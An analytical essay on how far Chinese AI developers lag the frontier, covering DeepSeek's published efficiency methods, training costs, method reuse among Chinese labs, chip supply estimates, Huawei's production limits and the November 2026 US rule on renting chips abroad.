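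By September, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. A fall in rank is weak evidence about the lag, because a few new models from the leading companies can push an older one down several places even if the leaders are improving no faster than before. In late November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, so the July and November scores are not directly comparable.

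An 18-point gap is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the lag of five or six weeks that the same index suggested in July. Some widening in late 2026 is likely, and chip supply may be one of the causes. The size of the widening in months is much less certain, because converting points to months requires the dates on which American models first passed 47 under the new method. Since mid-2025 the lag on the ECI has mostly been between four and eight months, and by September 2026 Chinese developers had not narrowed it for long enough to establish a trend towards zero.

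## What Chinese developers built from published methods

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai came within about four to eight months of the frontier with much smaller training runs than the largest American ones. Their technical reports describe in unusual detail how they did it. Anyone can check the reported architecture against the released weights, but outsiders have only the developers' word for the training costs and failed experiments.

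DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia chips with reduced link speed, and released it in December 2024. Most of the run's low cost came from four methods, each of which builds on earlier public work.

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. An ordinary model puts every token through all the feed-forward parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits these parameters into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

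Google researchers had published large models of this kind by 2021. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's own version uses smaller and more numerous experts, and sends every token through a shared one as well. Most layers of V3 have 256 experts, of which the router picks eight. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that an ordinary model of the same size would need. (An ordinary model of that size would presumably be more capable, so the real saving is smaller.)

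Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them. The usual remedy was to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a correction to each expert's score and uses the corrected score only to choose experts. After each training step, the correction falls by 0.001 for an overloaded expert and rises by 0.001 for an underloaded one. Suppose the last place for a token could go to either an overloaded expert with a score of 0.62 or an underloaded one with a score of 0.60. After 11 such steps, their corrected scores are 0.609 and 0.611, so the token goes to the underloaded expert.

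The mixture-of-experts method reduces arithmetic but not memory. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, which required a lot of traffic between chips.

### Compressed attention memory

When a model writes an answer, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. Without compression, each of V3's 128 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) would need 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value, a total of 32,768 per token in each layer. *Multi-head latent attention*, or MLA, compresses these to 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values when needed.

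At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens in a model with 61 layers would take

61 × 32,768 × 2 × 128,000 ≈ 512 gigabytes

without compression and about 9 gigabytes with it. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in its V2 model and kept it for V3. MLA reduces the memory needed to store keys and values by 98% compared with standard attention. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives a maximum of 93.3%, presumably because it compares MLA with a model that already saved some memory. Other developers had been saving memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values.

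MLA reduces memory use so that each chip can serve more users, which helps any developer short of chips. It doesn't address a weakness specific to the H800, because Nvidia had reduced that chip's link speed but not its memory capacity.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most developers trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 generation of chips, which includes the H800, can in theory work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Several research groups had published methods for using them, but few had shown that the methods worked for pretraining a large language model.

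Eight-bit numbers cover a narrow range of values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers by one factor so that the largest fits, but a single very large number can then make many small ones round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 numbers in the model's intermediate results and for every 128 × 128 block of parameters, so an outlier affects only its own group. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

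DeepSeek found that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. Its engineers therefore moved the partial sums to another part of the chip after every 128 terms and added them there in 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the prediction error by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

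This method eases shortages of both computing power and memory. But the addition problem came from the design of Nvidia's whole chip generation, so American developers with unrestricted H100s had it too.

### Overlapping communication with computation

With DeepSeek-V3's expert subnetworks spread across eight machines, its chips needed about as much time for communication as for computation. Doing one after the other would have left the chips' processors idle about half the time.

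DeepSeek also had to split the model by depth. Its layers sat in 16 groups on different chips, and each small batch of text went forwards through the groups to make predictions and backwards to work out corrections. Chips stand idle while this pipeline fills and empties. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives formulas for the idle time under three schedules. If a forward pass through one group takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, with half of the backward pass spent on the corrections to the weights, the formulas give 45 units of idle time for a schedule from 2018, 15 for ZeroBubble, published in 2023, and 14 for DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe. These figures ignore any time saved on communication.

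Under these assumptions, methods that were already public could achieve nearly all of the reduction in idle time. DualPipe's contribution is to pair a forward step with a backward step, so that one can use the processors while the other uses the network. This requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters.

DeepSeek also designed the routing around its network. Links between chips in the same machine carried 160 gigabytes a second, and links between machines carried 50. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines. A token crossed the slower link once for each machine, and the faster link then carried it to the right chip. Managing this traffic occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip.

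Of the four methods, this one is the most closely connected to sanctions, because Nvidia had slowed the links inside each machine for the Chinese market. The links between machines were even slower, but they were a common type that American H100 clusters also used, so DeepSeek would have had a good reason to hide the communication even with unrestricted chips.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.788 million H800-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people were surprised by how low this was, but the number of hours is believable. The pretraining run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations took 2.664 million of the hours, so each chip must have averaged

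3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

DeepSeek's figure is about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. EleutherAI had reported about 38% for an ordinary model trained with 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek needed nothing extraordinary to reach its figure.

By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3's chips, using 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe, did useful work at roughly the speed of a well-run 16-bit job. The large saving in computation came from using only 37 billion parameters per token. Much of the remaining engineering kept communication between chips from offsetting that saving.

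The dollar figure is narrower than it sounds. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Since the figure is simply hours multiplied by rent, it also contains nothing for:

- salaries
- collecting and cleaning the training text
- chips standing idle between runs
- serving the finished model to users.

Post-training accounts for 5,000 GPU hours, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distilling a model from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours can hardly include the GPU time used to train that model.

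Barnett estimates that DeepSeek's published innovations add about a sixth to the compute of the final run, but this excludes failures. Cottier estimates that for GPT-3 and Meta's replication of it, the total compute cost was three and a half to four times that of the final run. The same ratio would put the whole V3 project at about $20 million. This is a rough guess, and it assumes that a developer can rent the chips, which sanctions make difficult.

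### Reinforcement learning and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It hid most of the model's reasoning from users and published no training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later.

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Its method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares them. If answer i gets a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

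Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers slightly more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason developers choose problems of moderate difficulty, as Moonshot did in *Kimi K2* (2025).

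PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward from a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on language models for mathematics, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it didn't get the algorithm from OpenAI. The release of o1-preview showed that training models to reason at length was worthwhile, which fits Cottier's finding about GPT-3 that knowing an approach works can help more than knowing the details.

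DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, using only reinforcement learning, with no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek started with training on a small set of readable examples and added further rounds of training.

The gap was probably shorter than the four months between the release dates, since DeepSeek already had a model from the R1 series to distil when it published V3 in December. But four months is a poor estimate for a new entrant, because DeepSeek already had a training algorithm and a strong base model. A country with neither would have had to start much earlier.

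*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that within months OpenAI and Anthropic released closed models clearly better than R1, and that an update then brought R1 close to them again.

### Reuse between laboratories

Later Chinese models borrow from DeepSeek and from each other, as well as from American researchers.

| Model | Main parts from other laboratories | Main parts that were new or from the developer's own earlier work |
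|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | MLA and the layout of experts, from DeepSeek; the Muon optimiser, from American researchers | A way of keeping Muon stable, more experts, rewritten training text |
| GLM-5 series (from February 2026) | Sparse attention, from DeepSeek; in one later model, Moonshot's linear attention as well | Sharing one selection of tokens between several layers |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Muon, including Moonshot's work on it; wider connections between layers, from ByteDance | Two kinds of compressed attention, a constraint that stabilises the wider connections |
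| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | MLA, from DeepSeek; compressed experts, from Nvidia | Linear attention, links between distant layers, a new way to balance experts |

Kimi K2 is largely a modified version of DeepSeek's V3. Both have 61 layers and use eight routed experts and one shared expert per token. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, which by its own measurements cuts the compute needed to reach a given prediction error by a factor of about 1.15. It also halved the number of attention heads, because at a context length of 128,000 tokens the extra heads would have increased the compute for each answer by 83% and reduced the error by only about 1%.

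Moonshot's larger contribution was to the optimiser. In its tests, models trained with Muon learned more from the same text than models trained with AdamW, the usual choice, but some attention scores grew so large that they threatened to destabilise training. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever a score passes 100. It then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error. DeepSeek used AdamW for V3 and switched to Muon for V4, citing Moonshot's earlier work.

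V4 also changes how layers pass on their results. ByteDance researchers had proposed running several parallel streams between layers instead of one, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable in deep models. If each layer amplifies the signal by 10%, the signal is about 300 times as strong after 60 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) restricts the mixing between streams to tables of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one, which cannot amplify the signal. V4 kept V3's layout of experts with minor adjustments.

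Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5, and its report *GLM-5* (2026) cites the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper. In sparse attention, a small component called an indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the full calculation runs only on the highest-scoring ones. GLM-5.2 shares one indexer across every four sparse-attention layers, according to a reference in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, also reuses selections across layers, though it's unclear whether Z.ai's version influenced it.

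Kimi K3 combines methods from more sources. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls it a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model Moonshot had released the year before. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Moonshot's linear attention, which requires computation proportional to text length instead of its square. The other 24 use MLA.

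LatentMoE, which compresses the data going into the experts, is the one main component of K3 that Kimi Linear lacked. Nvidia also uses it in Nemotron 3 Ultra. *LatentMoE* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 95 billion parameters, and K3 is about 29 times larger than the largest of these. In November 2026 Moonshot replaced K3's 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines parts from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

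Moonshot claims that the changes between K2 and K3 together improved efficiency about 2.5-fold (*Kimi K3*, 2026). The models came out a year apart, so this is close to the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues report. But the figure is Moonshot's own estimate, and it includes better data and training recipes as well as architecture.

These dates give a rough value for d, the delay in learning methods, in the lag formula. V3's design reappeared in K2 after less than seven months, DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 after less than five, and LatentMoE in K3 after six. Much of that time presumably went into preparing and training the new model. At the growth rates used earlier, raising d from three months to six lengthens the lag by only 1.2 months, so slow adoption of published architecture is a minor part of the Chinese lag.

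### The limits developers report

DeepSeek's V3.2 paper of December 2025 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with the leading closed models, to fewer total training operations, and says that DeepSeek plans to use more. It also says that V3.2 typically has to write longer answers to match the quality of Gemini 3 Pro. Longer answers use more chip time per user, so part of the chip shortage moves from training to serving.

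DeepSeek did train V4 on more compute. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

for pretraining, about three times as much as V3. The two models came out 16 months apart, so DeepSeek's largest run grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, compared with the factor of 5 assumed for the leader in the lag formula. If the leaders' runs really grew that fast, DeepSeek lost ground in compute between V3 and V4.

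Most of V4's new architecture reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro uses 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2 used. DeepSeek still puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, a smaller gap than CAISI's estimate of eight months. DeepSeek also reports that V4 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro in knowledge.

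Moonshot draws a different conclusion from the same shortage. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a July 2026 commentary, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers have improved post-training quickly while most of their models remain at around a trillion parameters. It argues that if they keep refining models of that size, their results will converge and the gap to the closed frontier will widen. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, over three times as many as K2. Even pretraining it on the same amount of text as K2 would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as V4 Pro.

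Serving such a model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, recommends running it on linked systems of at least 64 AI chips. Moonshot had enough chips to train K3, but according to the July commentary, it had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it was short of compute. Moonshot also acknowledges in the announcement that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and offers a noticeably worse user experience.

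### Whether scarcity drove the inventions

Many people think sanctions backfired because a shortage of good chips forced Chinese engineers to find better methods, which made them competitive. Another interpretation is that the same engineers would have built better models with more chips.

DeepSeek's communication software is the best evidence that limited hardware pushed the company to work on efficiency. Its engineers restricted routing to suit the speed of their links and wrote low-level instructions to use the network more efficiently. A company with faster links would have had less reason to do this. DeepSeek's repeated work on reducing the memory that attention uses also makes sense for a company that has to serve many users with few chips. xAI's Grok 3 suggests that plentiful chips can make developers careless.

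Kimi K2 fits this reading poorly. Moonshot also trained it on H800s, yet rejected the two methods most closely associated with DeepSeek's shortage. It didn't use DualPipe because the required second copy of the parameters would have taken too much memory in a model of that size. It stored some data in 8 bits but calculated at higher precision, because its early tests suggested that 8-bit calculation might reduce quality. K2 still took only about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain and was among the best open-weight models at its release. Moonshot did keep DeepSeek's architecture, which is useful on any chip.

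Developers that can buy chips without restriction also try to save compute, because more efficient training lets them train a larger model on the same budget. Muon came from American researchers, and LatentMoE came from Nvidia, which designs AI chips itself.

The developers mostly support the second reading. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Developers may have an interest in blaming sanctions for their shortcomings, but DeepSeek and Moonshot used additional compute for larger runs when they could get it, which is consistent with what they say.

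Scarcity can direct engineers towards useful problems and still leave their models worse than they would have been. Sanctions would have helped overall only if the extra inventions were worth more than the missing chips. If a company has a tenth of the compute it would have had without sanctions, scarcity must make its methods ten times as efficient as they would have been to make up for the loss. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold improvement from a year of work, and much of that would surely have happened anyway.

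DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too. Since both sides gain, the American companies keep their advantage in compute. If Chinese developers had kept their methods secret, they would have preserved more of the advantage from them, but Moonshot and Z.ai could not have built on DeepSeek's work, and DeepSeek could not have built on Moonshot's version of Muon.

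The shortage of chips probably influenced which methods Chinese developers worked on, especially for communication between chips and for serving models. There is little evidence that it made their models better than they would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what they would have built if chip sales had been unrestricted in 2023.

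## Chip supply under sanctions and its effect on model releases

The effect of sanctions on Chinese models depends on how many chips their developers can still get. Analysts have estimated this number, and a November 2026 US rule may show what happens when developers lose access to some of them.

### The chips Chinese developers can use

Analysts usually count chips in *H100-equivalents*, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, mostly up to the end of 2025:

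| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About half of the legally bought compute comes from 1.5 million H20s. Each counts as 0.15 of an H100, although its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving finished models. Another quarter comes from the H800s that Nvidia sold before the October 2023 rule.

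A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated the total from how many chips China's AI companies would need for their work. This also gave about 2.8 million, but it involved so much guesswork that the match may be luck. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the table's first three rows.

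Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). It uses two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and prosecutors have found only about a quarter of all diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than half the compute that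 China bought legally.

Renting from cloud providers is China's largest source of computing power and the least certain. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists some known deals, including Tencent's agreement to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech's use of about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in Indonesia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents, estimated from reported deals. The upper bound, 9 million, is roughly everything cloud companies worldwide could rent out after supplying the leading American developers. King thinks the lower figure is more likely.

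Chinese developers can probably train large models on chips rented in distant data centres. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other, so the distance hardly matters. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

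The worldwide total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes over 70% of global AI compute to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies. Together they have at least 14 million H100-equivalents, five times China's total with rentals included and nearly eight times its total without rentals. Google has around 5 million. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. That ratio is lower than these totals imply, perhaps because American companies are buying so much this year.

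Even so, China's total compute is huge compared with the training runs its developers have described. If H100s ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's H800s did, pretraining V4 Pro would take about 10,800 of them for a month, or 0.4% of the country's estimated compute. Most of the rest presumably serves users, runs experiments or does work unrelated to language models. It also belongs to many companies that use several incompatible kinds of chip. A developer needs thousands of good chips in one place that it can spare from serving its users, so the national total is a poor guide to R, the compute ratio in the lag formula.

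### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia will make. Each Ascend is much weaker than an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes selling China advanced chips, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if none were exported or smuggled to China.

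Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, for its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. American controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips, and a less mature process also tends to leave more defects. In a simple model, the share of working dies, or *yield*, is

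yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. With an invented value of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C would work, compared with 45% of the 400 mm² dies in its newer 950. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei chose the smaller dies.

Poor yield makes each chip more expensive but doesn't seem to be what limits output. In the baseline scenario of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month, and a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 is 60,000.

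The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how the company copes:

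| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the units use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed that version for processing users' prompts, the stage of serving a model that depends least on memory speed. Fewer than one in six units uses Chinese HBM.

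If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands, and its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve. Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much compute, so more memory alone would not close the gap. Huawei's strongest chip of 2026, the 950DT, is about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

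Huawei competes better with systems of many connected chips than with single chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips at full speed, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 of its stronger chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the Huawei system uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026, but distant chips will have to share links, so the systems' performance will depend heavily on software.

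### Attempts to train on Ascend chips

Huawei's customers have also had trouble with its software. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's programming platform, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. ChinaTalk's count uses the on-paper specifications and treats each 910C as 77% of an H100. At 60%, the 650,000 910Cs would equal about 110,000 fewer H100s.

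In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI reports this second-hand and doesn't give the size of the model or the number of chips, so it is hard to know whether the failed run was full-scale or much smaller.

Huawei reports success with its own Pangu models. In 2025 it described training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. All the parameters work on every token, so pretraining took

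6 × (1.35 × 10¹¹) × (1.32 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

slightly more than DeepSeek needed for V4 Pro. Huawei also reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30% of their peak speed. If these figures are right, Ascend chips can finish a large pretraining run. But they come from the company that sells the chips, and its engineers know the hardware better than any customer does. Pangu is weak evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot could do the same at short notice.

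The evidence on Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is weaker. The company said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips, a much smaller job than training a leading language model. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA (2026), says Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Ascend-based systems. DeepSeek is also moving its software libraries from CUDA to CANN, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware). Neither account shows that either company has trained a flagship language model on Chinese chips alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that models trained fully on domestic chips will be "the real benchmark going forward".

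### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could apparently rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a company from Macau or a D:5 country such as China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (The National Law Review, 2026). A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

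The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 units each, so the threshold of 12 million units equals about 760 H100s. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 units, so about 330 would reach the threshold.

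At 35% of their 16-bit peak, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about five months, but V4 Pro's would take 14 months. The rule therefore still allows post-training and small models but makes a current flagship run impractical. By the same arithmetic, Tencent's 15,000 B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, could do V4 Pro's pretraining in nine days, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips could do it in about eight weeks. INF Tech's cluster is thus large enough to train the best-documented Chinese models, although Tan considers it far too small to train a frontier model. Tan is right about a model like Grok 4, which would take the cluster nearly eight years.

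BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers" that share workloads, so a company can't avoid the limit simply by splitting its work between sites. The rule also applies if a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS decides applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.

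A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences, except for certain preapproved companies.

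BIS also claims such rentals were illegal all along. Its 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads that phrase as covering chips abroad when such a company rents their computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this will surprise many companies, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Still, the threat of penalties for past rentals might make operators turn away Chinese customers even where BIS would have granted a licence.

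Chinese developers may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. According to Tan, BIS has limited power there, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended BIS's authority to remote access, passed the House of Representatives, but BIS issued its rule without waiting for it to become law. Chinese developers seem to have preferred data centres elsewhere, probably because American agencies can more easily monitor those in the United States.

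### What changed in the first weeks and what developers fear

The first effects were on chip supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, describes several, drawing partly on other outlets' reporting. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and looked harder for capacity in Europe. By then, data centres in Asia had spare chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

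Only one model was late. Reuters' unnamed sources say that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source blames this partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation. The new rule can't explain much of the delay, since it took effect that month and gave existing services 90 days. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters mentions the rule only as a possible cause of further delay.

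The larger delays are still forecasts. One source said the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, most recently K3 in July 2026. According to a person who knows its operations, Moonshot expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. That would be about six months later than on the old schedule.

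A delay that long is plausible for a developer that depends as heavily on rented chips as Moonshot reportedly does. At the growth rates used in the lag formula, losing three quarters of its compute would set a developer back about six months. If rentals make up 36% of China's total compute and the loss were spread evenly across developers, ending all renting would add only about two months. But the forecast comes from an unnamed person, and people close to these companies may have reasons to exaggerate while BIS is still accepting comments on the rule. The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, whereas case-by-case licensing and the 750-chip allowance could still allow some access.

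### What would identify the effect of sanctions

The November rule is closer to a natural experiment than earlier controls were, because it should affect some developers much more than others. VOA quotes Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while others train at home on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Researchers could compare how the two groups' release schedules and lags change after February 2027. If Moonshot's release interval grew by six months and DeepSeek's by two, the four-month difference would be a first estimate of the rule's effect.

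That estimate would still be rough. American companies are blocking distillation at the same time, and Reuters' source says this has slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If it buys Ascend chips that DeepSeek, in the comparison group, would otherwise have had, DeepSeek would slow down too and the difference between them would shrink. Each developer makes only one or two major releases a year, so a single failed training run could look like a policy effect.

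Chan's comments to VOA suggest another way to separate the causes. He expects the distillation defences to hurt post-training for intermediate releases first, and the limits on renting to hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, tighter chip supply should delay flagships while smaller updates continue. Z.ai's recent releases fit that pattern. It released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, while GLM-5.5 was late. But ordinary engineering problems could explain the delay just as well, because GLM-5.5 is about four times as large.

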